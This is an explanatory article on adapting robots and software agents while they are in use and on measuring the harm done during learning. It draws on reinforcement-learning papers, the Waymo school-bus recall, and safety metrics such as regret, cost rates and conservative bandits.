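# Adapting robots and other AI agents while they are in use, and the harm done while they learn

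## Background: policies, deployment and changes in the world

Online adaptation means changing the behaviour of a robot or software agent while it is in use, in response to the conditions it encounters. Machine-learning researchers also call it test-time adaptation, because they count everything after training as test time. It is needed because conditions rarely stay as they were in training. Floors get wet, parts wear out, and websites change their layout. An agent that could adapt while in use would not have to wait for its makers to retrain it, but it would have to learn by acting where a wrong action can break something or hurt someone.

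A four-legged robot might stumble while inspecting an industrial plant because the motor in its right hind knee has begun to fail and the leg no longer swings forward as fast as the controller commands. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) discuss an inspection robot with a joint fault and point out that further experiments with its gait could worsen the damage or endanger the equipment around it. But without some experimentation, the robot may not be able to walk at all.

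### Policies and Markov decision processes

The robot's state at each instant consists of the angles and speeds of its joints, the tilt of its body and its position on the route. The robot takes an action, here a set of commands to its motors, and enters a new state. It also receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. For example, the reward might be small and positive for covering ground at the right speed, with a large deduction for a fall. The robot's policy is the rule that picks an action from what the robot observes, and it is now usually a neural network.

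Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains such policies by trial and error, treats the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a doctoral dissertation, writes it as

M = ⟨S, A, R, P⟩

where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that this action leads to the state s′; for a walking robot it amounts to the physics of legs and floor. A policy π assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. Its quality lies in the return, the sum of the rewards that follow a time t:

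Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The optimal policy π* is the one with the highest expected return.

The formalism assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, that the agent observes the full state, and that P and R never change. A failing knee violates the last assumption, because the same command in the same posture now has a different result. In principle, defining the state to include the health of every motor would keep P constant. But if no sensor reports that health, the agent no longer observes the full state, which violates the second assumption.

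### Training, exploration and the frozen policy

Training makes actions more likely if they led to a high return and less likely if they led to a low one. If an agent always took the action that currently looks best, it would never find out about better ones, so it must also explore, which means taking actions for what they reveal and not only for their expected reward. The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. More elaborate methods add a bonus to the agent's reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Exploration leaves less time for exploiting what the policy already does well, and how to divide time between the two is one of the oldest problems in the field.

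Exploring in a simulator uses computing time but does little harm. Domberg and Schildbach trained a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot common in research and industry, for 25 million steps, and its falls hurt nobody. A physical robot can cause harm while it explores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper lists this problem, safe exploration, alongside distributional shift, in which habits that a robot learned while cleaning an office, for example, might be dangerous on a factory floor. An agent that adapts in use has both problems at once, because it has to experiment in unfamiliar surroundings.

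Developers usually avoid all this by ending learning at deployment. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the traditional "train-then-infer" pattern, in which developers optimise a model, freeze it, and expect it to perform without further modification. A frozen policy is one that does not change after deployment. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that if one suits its surroundings badly, human experts have to build another from new data. Balloch gives two examples from game programs. After a handful of games, the human player MaNa found a strategy that the StarCraft program AlphaStar could not counter, and researchers found one that beat the Go program KataGo 14 times out of 15. Neither program adapted, so the same strategies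 would have kept working.

### Novelties

Balloch studies only novelties, which he defines as sudden changes that nobody could anticipate and that the agent has not seen before. A novelty turns a source process into a target process, so the agent learned its policy in M_source but now has to act in M_target. The environment includes everything except the agent's decision-making model, so the agent's legs and sensors are part of it. The knee fault therefore changes P. The agent still has all its earlier motor commands, but one of them now has a weaker effect.

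Balloch's definition covers only changes that leave the agent's mission, the number of actions and the format of the observations fixed. It also treats change as a single step, whereas a real knee may wear out over weeks. He acknowledges that slow wear can be represented as a series of small steps, but that description omits the cause and course of the decline, which a maintenance engineer would want to know. Some changes, which Balloch calls nuisance novelties, following earlier work, do not affect the best course of action. Fresh paint on the pipes could be one, and a method that reacts to every surprise will waste effort on such changes.

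Among the changes that matter, he distinguishes barriers, shortcuts and deltas by how they affect the length of the best solution. The classification goes back to *NovGrid* (2022), a test environment in which an agent moves about a grid, picks up keys, opens doors and tries to reach a goal. A barrier makes the best solution longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two, or lava that the agent could cross becomes deadly. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when a locked door is now unlocked, or deadly lava becomes safe to cross. A delta changes the solution but not its length, as when the blue key opens the door instead of the yellow one.

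After a delta, a frozen policy can fail completely even though the task is no harder than before, because it keeps fetching the yellow key. After a shortcut, it keeps succeeding by the old route, so its reward does not drop and does not reveal the change. An agent can miss a shortcut even when it is free to learn. In one of Balloch's experiments, DreamerV2, a method that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model, never found the way across the harmless lava.

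The lava example also shows why learning about a change can be dangerous. Lava squares look the same before and after the change, so the agent has to step on one to find out whether it is safe or deadly. To discover that lava has become safe, it must step onto a square that has ended the episode every time so far. If lava has become deadly, the agent discovers this when the step ends the episode. In a grid world, an agent that guesses wrong loses one episode, and the program then resets the grid.

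The failing knee is most naturally classed as a barrier, because the best limp is slower than the old walk, but one cannot be sure of that beforehand. Balloch lengthens the thigh of a simulated two-legged walker from 0.15 to 0.3 metres and counts the change as a delta, because an equally good gait exists for the new body. The robot may have to find such a gait for the weak knee before anyone can tell that it exists. The classification also does not measure hazard. After a delta, the new route may be no longer than the old one but still pass a stairwell.

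### Robustness and adaptation

Developers can make an agent robust to change before deployment or let it adapt afterwards. To make it robust, they vary friction, load and motor strength during training until one policy copes with all the variations. An agent that adapts changes its behaviour after it has met the actual conditions. Control engineers have long made the same distinction. Domberg and Schildbach recount that passive fault-tolerant control is designed to tolerate expected faults, whereas active fault-tolerant control monitors the machine and reconfigures the controller as it runs. The classical methods are reliable and need little data, but engineers must derive a model by hand from physical principles, which has limited these methods to fairly simple systems.

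Robustness is the better choice where it suffices, because the deployed machine then doesn't need to experiment. If the developers had weakened each motor at random in the simulator, the inspection robot might have made it back with a limp. But they would have had to anticipate weak motors and every other problem the robot could meet. Balloch argues that in complex environments, making a system robust enough to need no adaptation can take an intractable amount of data, time and computation. Dupoux and colleagues add that a larger training set cannot remove the mismatch between training and use, because real life always contains unseen cases and keeps changing.

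Training for robustness can make later adaptation harder. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only from stored recordings, and its methods commonly penalise actions that the recordings do not cover, because the data does not show how those actions would turn out. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy trained this way may give almost no probability to actions that would be useful after a change, and that later learning then has trouble recovering them. For example, recordings of a healthy robot are unlikely to include hopping on three legs. This is a position paper, and the demonstrations it cites of adaptive policies outperforming static ones come from bandit-like problems, which are far simpler than walking. Ni, Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that some caution may still be necessary.

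The border between robustness and adaptation is not quite sharp. Ni and colleagues write the general form of the policy as a function of the history hₜ = (s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, …, sₜ), not just the present state. With such a policy, the robot can walk differently after three stumbles than before them, even though the network's weights have not changed. They count this as adaptation, which is a reason not to take "essentially nothing" too literally.

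### Responses to a novelty

When the robot's knee fails, the plant's operators have several options. One is to let the robot keep using its frozen policy. This is right for a nuisance novelty and tolerable for a shortcut, but with a bad knee the robot will probably fall.

One option is to stop the robot. A robot that lies down and waits for a mechanic does no further harm unless it blocks an escape route. Stopping is not always neutral, as Amodei and colleagues observed with the example of an agent carrying a heavy box. It also depends on a mechanic being available. Domberg and Schildbach contrast the plant robot with a rover stuck on another planet, which has to keep adapting even at the risk of further strain, because no help will come.

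The third possibility is offline retraining, in which engineers train a new policy on stored data, away from the task, and then install it. The data must cover walking on the damaged knee, and often the only source of such data is the robot walking badly under its old policy.

Alternatively, the robot can adapt online. Domberg and Schildbach tried this in simulation with a fault much like the one in the plant. They cut the speed of the three actuators in ANYmal's right hind leg to a third and let the policy go on learning. The robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell over, but its gait steadied after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, on average over nine runs. In another run, it never steadied and the adaptation had to be stopped. Four minutes is impressively short, but it is long enough for several falls onto a concrete floor. Domberg and Schildbach warn that a robot using reinforcement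 learning still has to make a mistake several times before it learns not to repeat it. Theorists use the term "regret" for the reward lost in the meantime, compared with the best policy for the new conditions.

Operators can also combine these options. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that the plant robot adapt only enough to reach a safe zone, then wait there for repair.

### Why an agent is harder to adapt than an image classifier

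Many test-time adaptation techniques come from image classification, where the results are encouraging. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a network trained on clean pictures on unlabelled batches of 200 corrupted ones. They used 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. For each batch, the method TENT recalculates the averages and spreads the network uses to normalise its internal signals, then adjusts a few scaling parameters to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes the network more confident in its answers. Accuracy rose by 13.29 percentage points on average. Each of the three methods they compared did worse than the unadapted network in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly where the corruption was mild and there was little to correct.

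In their notation an update has the form

θₜ = 𝒜(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, Bₜ for the current batch and 𝒜 for the adaptation procedure. The batch does not depend on θ. Guha Majumdar and Saha could show every method the identical sequence of pictures, because a picture of a frog stays the same however the network labels the one before it. They could also start each condition with a fresh copy of the original network.

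For an agent, the batch does depend on θ. The policy with parameters θₜ picks the action aₜ, the next state comes from P(· | sₜ, aₜ), and that state becomes part of the data for the next update. *VANE* (2026), which presents a method for adapting robot policies that take images and language as input, identifies this loop as the added difficulty: an update changes the agent's later actions, which changes the data available for further adaptation. If the robot responds to one stumble by putting less weight on the bad leg, it gathers less evidence about what the leg can still bear. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026) describes how errors spread when an agent follows verbal directions through a building. One wrong update sends the agent to different places, the signals it collects there distort the next update, and eventually one failure leads to another.

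Passive observation is only a partial solution. Dupoux and colleagues distinguish between learning by observation and learning by action, and note that a system that only observes has difficulty telling correlation from causation. To find out whether the knee gives way because of the slope or the load, the robot has to put load on it. The answer may also come late, because a fall can result from a step taken moments earlier. Niu and colleagues describe feedback in robotics as delayed, dependent on the agent's actions and often relevant to safety. A robot that misplaces a foot may fall before anyone can correct the mistake, whereas a classifier's wrong label can be discarded.

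Software agents can be in this loop too. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes an agent that works through a series of tasks with a person and updates itself after each one, so the person does the next task with Aᵗ⁺¹ instead of Aᵗ. A bad update after one session therefore affects the record from which the agent learns in the next. If the agent deleted a file during a session, reverting the agent to an earlier version does not restore the file.

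## Why deployed systems cannot always be taken offline for retraining

Operators usually retrain a deployed policy offline when it starts to do badly. Companies that run recommender systems, for example, often wait until performance drops far enough and then retrain the model, either from scratch or from the old network. Balloch calls this the simplest way to adapt a model to changing data. He adds that someone must still decide how large a drop should trigger retraining, and that operators cannot always take a robot offline to do it.

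### The argument from data collection

Balloch argues against relying on offline retraining because engineers need data from the changed conditions, and often, as with the bad knee, only the deployed machine can supply them. The machine has to gather these data before it can be retrained, so it works badly in the meantime, running a policy that no longer fits. Balloch calls this undesirable and potentially dangerous.

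Engineers who know exactly what has changed can reproduce it in a simulator. If a mechanic measured the inspection robot's bad knee and found it moving at a third of its former speed, engineers could slow the simulated knee to match and train a new gait while the real robot lay still. The measurement is also data from the changed conditions, but collecting it takes little effort and hurts nobody. However, simulators leave things out. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) notes that policies trained in simulation do poorly in the real world because the two differ. Better methods can greatly reduce the need for real data. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) cites work on robotic grasping that needed 5,000 real samples instead of 580,000, though 5,000 attempts would still be a lot for a robot with a damaged leg.

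People can gather the data too. A test driver can take a robotaxi through new roadworks, and an operator can steer the inspection robot by remote control, more carefully than its old policy would. But not every learning method can use these recordings. On-policy methods learn only from actions that the current policy chose, and they discard each batch of experience after using it. Off-policy methods can learn from anybody's recordings, but they often did worse in the computer systems that Hamadanian and colleagues studied. Also, few people could command a dozen leg motors at once.

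In a fleet, one machine can collect data for the rest, but that machine still has to operate in the changed conditions. The data also helps only with changes the machines share, such as heavy rain that affects every taxi in a city, and not with a worn knee in one robot. Stopping a machine prevents further harm but also ends its supply of data, so retraining it offline is an alternative only if the data can come from somewhere else.

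Hamadanian and colleagues strengthen Balloch's argument by pointing out that retraining on newly observed data is often not enough, because an agent has to explore again to learn new behaviour. If a robot with a bad knee keeps using its old gait, recordings of it stumbling don't show a better way to walk. Somebody may therefore have to run deliberate experiments in addition to tolerating the bad performance.

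Waiting for a retrained policy has drawbacks, but online adaptation isn't necessarily better. Like an agent waiting for retraining, an agent that adapts in use starts with the outdated policy and collects its data by performing badly, and it also runs experiments of its own. Its advantage is speed, since it can act on a lesson within minutes, while engineers have to collect a data set, then train, test and install a new policy. But some of the engineers' time goes into testing, which an agent that updates itself on the spot skips.

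### What stopping costs

The argument is strongest when the machine cannot stop. An aircraft in flight needs some controller to fly it to a runway, and even ten seconds without control input affects its flight. Engineers on the ground can retrain the policy only for later flights.

A planetary rover is out of reach, but it can usually stand still for days while engineers study its data and radio new software to it. Domberg and Schildbach's stranded rover has to keep adapting because nobody can repair it, not because it is short of time. If the ground is stable, its operators can let it try one small movement and then think about the result overnight.

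Robotaxis and inspection robots can stop, but stopping can cause harm. An inspection robot misses its round and may miss a leak. A taxi company loses fares, and its cars may be in the way wherever they stop. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stalled at dead traffic lights and blocked streets. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*, a second-hand account from the aggregator Head Topics, reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The harm also depends on when the system stops. For a few seconds, a robotaxi in the middle lane of a freeway is much like the aircraft, because it cannot stop safely.

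Many software agents are easy to pause. If an agent that sorts invoices stops for a day, the invoices can be sorted later. Often the operator can stop the learning without stopping the service. Hamadanian and colleagues simulated a program that forwards requests to a group of servers and sends a duplicate to a second server when the first is slow. A learning agent decided how long to wait before sending the duplicate. When the agent trained without safeguards, the delay for the slowest requests could grow without bound, but it stayed bounded when a simple default policy took over in unsafe conditions. However, halting a software agent halfway through moving a database can leave the data in a worse state than either finishing the move or never starting it.

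### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, driverless Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove past them. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The incidents happened while Waymo kept the fleet running and worked on a fix.

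Waymo traced the fault to its software release of 20 August 2025, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

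The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault happened on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send the fix out ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In the eight weeks from the first known event to the last installation, Waymo counted 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after every affected car had the new software.

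Police for Austin's school district discovered that Waymo cars were illegally passing its buses when an incident in Atlanta prompted them to review footage from cameras on the buses. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the police had found 19 violations. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district complained that five of these came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the correction at that point, so some of the five cars may have had the old version.

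The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem. The district's lawyer wrote that Waymo could not "continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix", according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district was making Balloch's complaint on behalf of the people in the road. Waymo refused, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company defended its record as better than that of human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in the district. That figure covers all human traffic in the district, so a fair comparison would need to account for how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

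By late January 2026, CBS News had reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, uses video to reconstruct one that took place on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop correctly. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

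Correcting the August fault could not have prevented a wrong answer from Michigan, so the violations evidently had more than one cause. Education Week (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

NHTSA has since reopened the question of whether the repair worked. It announced on 9 November 2026 that it had begun a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. A recall query is an investigation, not a finding of fault, and the repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most came after it. The faulty release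 was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query, so the rate could have fallen by three quarters and still left more incidents after the repair than before it. But there should have been no later incidents if the repair had fully worked and the August fault had been the only cause.

None of this began with a novelty in Balloch's sense, since the buses behaved as they always had and Waymo itself changed the cars' decision-making. But the order of events matches his argument, because the engineers found the fault by studying cars that were already committing it on public roads. Online adaptation would probably not have helped. A learner given rewards for progress and penalties for collisions would have been rewarded each time it passed a bus without hitting anyone.

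Waymo also had the option of restricting when and where its cars drove, without stopping the whole fleet. In 2026, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy for the risk that its cars would drive into closed freeway construction zones, according to an NHTSA recall notice. Another NHTSA notice describes tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim measure after Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. Keeping cars away from school buses for a few hours a day would have been a similar restriction.

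### Learning without an end

Behdin and colleagues go further than Balloch, arguing in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, in which the world is too complex for the agent to master with its capacity and training, but it still receives a reward signal while in use. They exempt cases such as the checkers program whose developers provably solved the game, because it has nothing left to learn.

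They distinguish four sources of change after deployment. An agent's own actions can alter its surroundings, as when a recommender keeps suggesting one kind of film and so changes its users' tastes. The surroundings also change on their own, through seasons, worn hardware or shifting markets. The people in charge may want something new, for instance because a regulation has changed. And the agent will sooner or later meet situations that no finite training could cover, including rare disasters that it has wrongly treated as impossible. This list is broader than that of Balloch, who holds the agent's mission fixed and considers only sudden changes.

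The Markov decision process suits this picture badly, because it implies an optimal policy that, once found, makes further learning pointless. Behdin and colleagues replace it with a history process, in which the environment is a function

e : H × A → Δ(O)

from the history of everything that has happened, together with the next action, to a probability distribution over the next observation. Once a history hₜ has occurred, the agent can never go back behind it. A learning rule σ : H → Δ(Π) uses the history to choose among the policies Π that the agent can represent. Some learning rules eventually settle on one policy, for example because the size of their updates shrinks to zero. The problem calls for continual learning if the best learning rule never settles.

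Behdin and colleagues say that deployed agents usually face such problems because no policy available to them is optimal. This does not quite follow, since a robot with no optimal policy available might still do best by picking the least bad one and keeping it. Further learning is worthwhile because the world keeps changing, so the argument depends mostly on the four sources.

They call the usual practice train-then-fix, and they expect performance under it to follow a sawtooth. Performance decays after deployment until it falls below a threshold set by human experts, retraining restores it, and the decay starts again. An agent that kept learning would avoid the long declines. The sawtooth only illustrates what they expect, but they also ran a small experiment, the Rusting Pendulum.

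In this simulation an agent applies torque to a hinged rod and tries to swing it upright and hold it there. If θ is the angle from upright, ω the rod's angular speed and A the torque, the speed changes at each step according to

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + [ (3g/2l) sin θₜ + (3/ml²) Aₜ − bₜ ωₜ ] Δt

where m and l are the rod's mass and length and g is gravity. The last term in the brackets stands for the rust. Its coefficient bₜ grows roughly with the square of time, plus some noise, so a torque that once swung the rod to the top later falls short. The reward is −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 A²), which is highest when the rod stands upright and still.

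The agent learned by Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method, in a single run of 250,000 steps without resets. Every 30,000 steps, Behdin and colleagues saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as friction rose beyond what they had learned to handle, while the learning agent stayed close to its best performance. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs, though Behdin and colleagues show the gap only in plots and acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow it.

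The experiment is good evidence that a frozen policy performs worse as the physics drifts. In one respect the setup even favours the frozen copies, because each came from an agent that had just been practising with the rust and so had the benefit of fresh data that a real retraining team would have had to collect. But the rust builds up gradually, which gives the learner time to adapt, whereas a motor can fail in an instant. A pendulum that swings the wrong way also loses only reward, so the experiment does not measure how much harm learning does to a machine that can fall over.

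### Whether frozen policies are safer

The case for freezing a policy is that test results for it stay valid. Engineers can run the fixed policy through as many situations as they like, list its failures and work out the limits of its performance. If the agent keeps learning, its policy may change, and those results may no longer apply.

Behdin and colleagues state this objection fairly and reply that freezing the policy is not a workable alternative. Because the world changes, a fixed policy will either degrade in unsafe ways or need human intervention, and both carry risks. They add that the large literature on safe reinforcement learning reflects a need to adapt in order to stay safe.

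The reply works against a proposal to freeze a policy permanently. It is much weaker against a proposal to freeze each version, monitor it, restrict or stop it when it performs badly, and test its replacement. Human intervention carries risks, as the remote assistant's mistake shows, but Behdin and colleagues do not show that these exceed the risks of an agent that updates itself. The number of papers on safe learning is evidence that researchers want it, but not that they have achieved it. Behdin and colleagues also advise practitioners to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner misbehaves, and such a policy is useful largely because it does not change with the learner.

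They also concede that periodic retraining is itself a form of continual learning, and that the difference is whether the agent or a person decides when to update. The two can be similar in practice. The code editor Cursor, for example, replaces its suggestion model every couple of hours. They also limit their claim in cases where the reward is unreliable. A robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in a well-instrumented factory but very little in somebody's home, and the Waymo cars likewise got little feedback from the buses.

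The school-bus case provides evidence for both sides. Waymo validated its correction before installing it, and cars still passed buses afterwards, so testing a fixed system can miss situations it will meet on a public road. But the August fault arrived with an update, and Waymo's engineers could trace it to one release because they knew which version every car was running. If all 3,067 cars had been learning separately, the engineers might have had to search a different version for each car.

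## Measuring the cost of the learning period

The learning period starts when an agent encounters something new and ends when it performs acceptably again. During this time a robot may work slowly, break safety rules, damage itself or hurt someone. Researchers measure these losses in several ways, and the same agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Regret

If rₜ is the reward that the agent earns at step t, and r*ₜ is the reward that the best policy for the current conditions would have earned at that step, the regret over T steps is

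Regret(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

A frozen policy that earns 0.1 less than the best policy at every step has a regret of 0.1T after T steps. If an agent learns, its loss per step shrinks and its regret grows more slowly over time. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) write in *Conservative Bandits* that an agent is failing to learn unless its regret grows more slowly than T, and they regard growth in proportion to √T or log T as good. With a regret of √T, the average loss per step falls from 0.01 after 10,000 steps to 0.001 after a million.

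Regret puts every kind of loss on one scale. A robot that limps for an hour can have the same regret as one that walks briskly and knocks somebody over, if the penalty for the collision equals the reward lost by limping. The designer has to choose that penalty before training, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there is no way to check beforehand which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

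### Safety costs, violations and irreversible states

Ray and colleagues therefore recommend scoring harm separately from the task. At each step the agent receives a reward rₜ and also a cost cₜ, which is zero unless something unsafe happens. The cumulative safety cost is

C(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ cₜ

and the number of violations is

N(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ 1[cₜ > 0]

where the bracket counts 1 for a step with a cost and 0 for any other step. The two sums agree, apart from a constant factor, if every violation costs the same. This is the case in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid, and *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) accordingly treats cumulative cost there as a count of violations. But a count depends on what one counts. If a robot leans on a person for ten seconds and its controller takes 50 steps a second, that is either 500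 violations or one.

It also matters when one measures. Many researchers test the finished policy over E episodes and report its average cost per episode:

J = (1/E) Σᵢ₌₁ᴱ Σₜ cᵢ,ₜ

where cᵢ,ₜ is the cost at step t of episode i. This describes how safe the agent became and leaves out what it did while it was learning. Ray and colleagues want a measure that covers all of the agent's actual experience, and they propose the cost rate, C(T)/T, with T running over the whole of training. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports both figures. The cost rate has a weakness of its own, because 100 falls in 10,000 steps give a rate of 0.01, while the same 100 falls followed by 990,000 uneventful steps give 0.0001. In a benchmark where every agent trains for the same number of steps, this does no harm. Someone comparing deployed robots should ask for the total as well.

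Some harm is permanent. An irreversible state is one from which the agent cannot return to normal operation, such as a broken leg or an injured bystander. If S_irr is the set of such states, the probability of ever reaching one within T steps is

P_irr(T) = P(sₜ ∈ S_irr for some t ≤ T) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_T)

where qₜ is the chance of entering an irreversible state at step t if the agent has avoided them until then. Small chances add up. At 1 in 10,000 per run, the probability of at least one permanent failure in 10,000 runs is about 63%.

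Ray and colleagues mention two ways of limiting rare, large losses that an average would hide. The first is a chance constraint, P(Σ cₜ ≥ C) ≤ d, which limits the probability that the total cost reaches C to at most d. If entering an irreversible state has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, setting C = 1 makes this a limit on P_irr. The second is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. However, they are sceptical of defining safety as reversibility. A robot's job may require irreversible actions, such as sawing a plank to length.

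### Balloch's measures of adaptation

Balloch has four measures of how an agent copes with a novelty:

- Resilience is the gap between the agent's best performance before the novelty and its performance afterwards without adaptation.
- One-shot adaptive performance is how well it does after a single episode in the new conditions.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level at which it finally settles.
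- Adaptive efficiency is the number of interactions it needs to get there. In his experiments, this means the number of steps until the agent reaches 95% of its maximum performance.

None of the four measures includes the harm done while the agent learns. Resilience measures the frozen policy, one-shot performance measures a single point early in the learning period, and asymptotic performance measures only its end. Adaptive efficiency covers the whole period but counts only its length. In one of Balloch's tests, lava that used to be harmless begins to destroy the agent. DreamerV2 needed about 1.05 million steps to adapt, and WorldCloner, Balloch's own method, which learns explicit rules about its environment, needed 1.07 million. The two are about equally good by this measure, but it doesn't count how often each agent walked into the lava, which would have destroyed a physical robot each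 time.

Adaptive efficiency can also leave out the worst cases altogether. In a comparison of exploration methods, Balloch calculated it only from runs in which the agent had converged both before and after the novelty. When lava turned deadly, an exploration method called RE3 needed about 0.9 million steps on average and plain PPO, a standard learning method, needed 2.6 million. Balloch also reports a score that includes runs that never recovered:

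Tr-AUC = ½ [ max r_S + (1/K) Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ rᵢ,T ]

Tr-AUC averages the final reward on the old task, max r_S, with the mean of K rewards earned while adapting to the new one. RE3 scored slightly lower than PPO, 0.68 against 0.74, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Tr-AUC falls when an agent recovers slowly, so it does reflect lost reward, but it cannot distinguish reward lost by being slow from reward lost by dying.

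### Staying close to a baseline

These measures describe a learning period after it has happened. Wu and colleagues instead set a limit that the agent must stay within throughout. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The agent's choices do not change its situation. Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new website designs but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. An ordinary bandit algorithm might break that limit in the first week, because it experiments most early on.

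Their conservative constraint compares the agent with a baseline, the company's existing design. If r⁰ₛ is what the baseline would have earned in round s, the agent must satisfy

Σₛ₌₁ᵗ rₛ ≥ (1 − α) Σₛ₌₁ᵗ r⁰ₛ  for every t

For the company, α is 0.1. The difference between the two sides is the agent's budget. Each time the agent plays the baseline, whose average reward is μ₀, the budget grows by αμ₀ on average, and the agent can use the surplus for experiments.

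The algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each arm's average reward. It picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate and plays it if the budget would stay at or above zero, assuming all the pessimistic estimates are right. Otherwise, it plays the baseline. Suppose α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5. Each round of the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget, while an untried arm might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45. The agent must therefore play the baseline nine times before its first experiment.

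This caution costs extra regret. With K alternatives to the baseline and n rounds, an unconstrained algorithm of this type has a regret of order √(nKL), where L is a factor that grows very slowly with n. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Conservative UCB keeps the constraint and has a regret of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

The second term is the regret added by the constraint. Halving the permitted loss α doubles this term, but it hardly grows with time, so its share of the total regret shrinks in a long deployment. A simpler strategy, which plays only the baseline until it has built up enough slack to experiment freely, can multiply the total regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 with the numbers above. Wu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case.

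The guarantee assumes that each arm's average reward stays the same. If the rewards can change arbitrarily, the best bound Wu and colleagues could prove on the penalty rises to order KL²/(αμ₀)², and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the increase. The guarantee also concerns average rewards, so the rewards the agent actually receives can still fall below the limit by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards actually received.

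Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions change their situation. In a bandit problem, playing the baseline always adds to the budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the constraint to Markov decision processes and notes that, in these, returning to the baseline policy may not help immediately. For example, if an experiment has left a robot on its side, its old gait earns no reward until it gets up.

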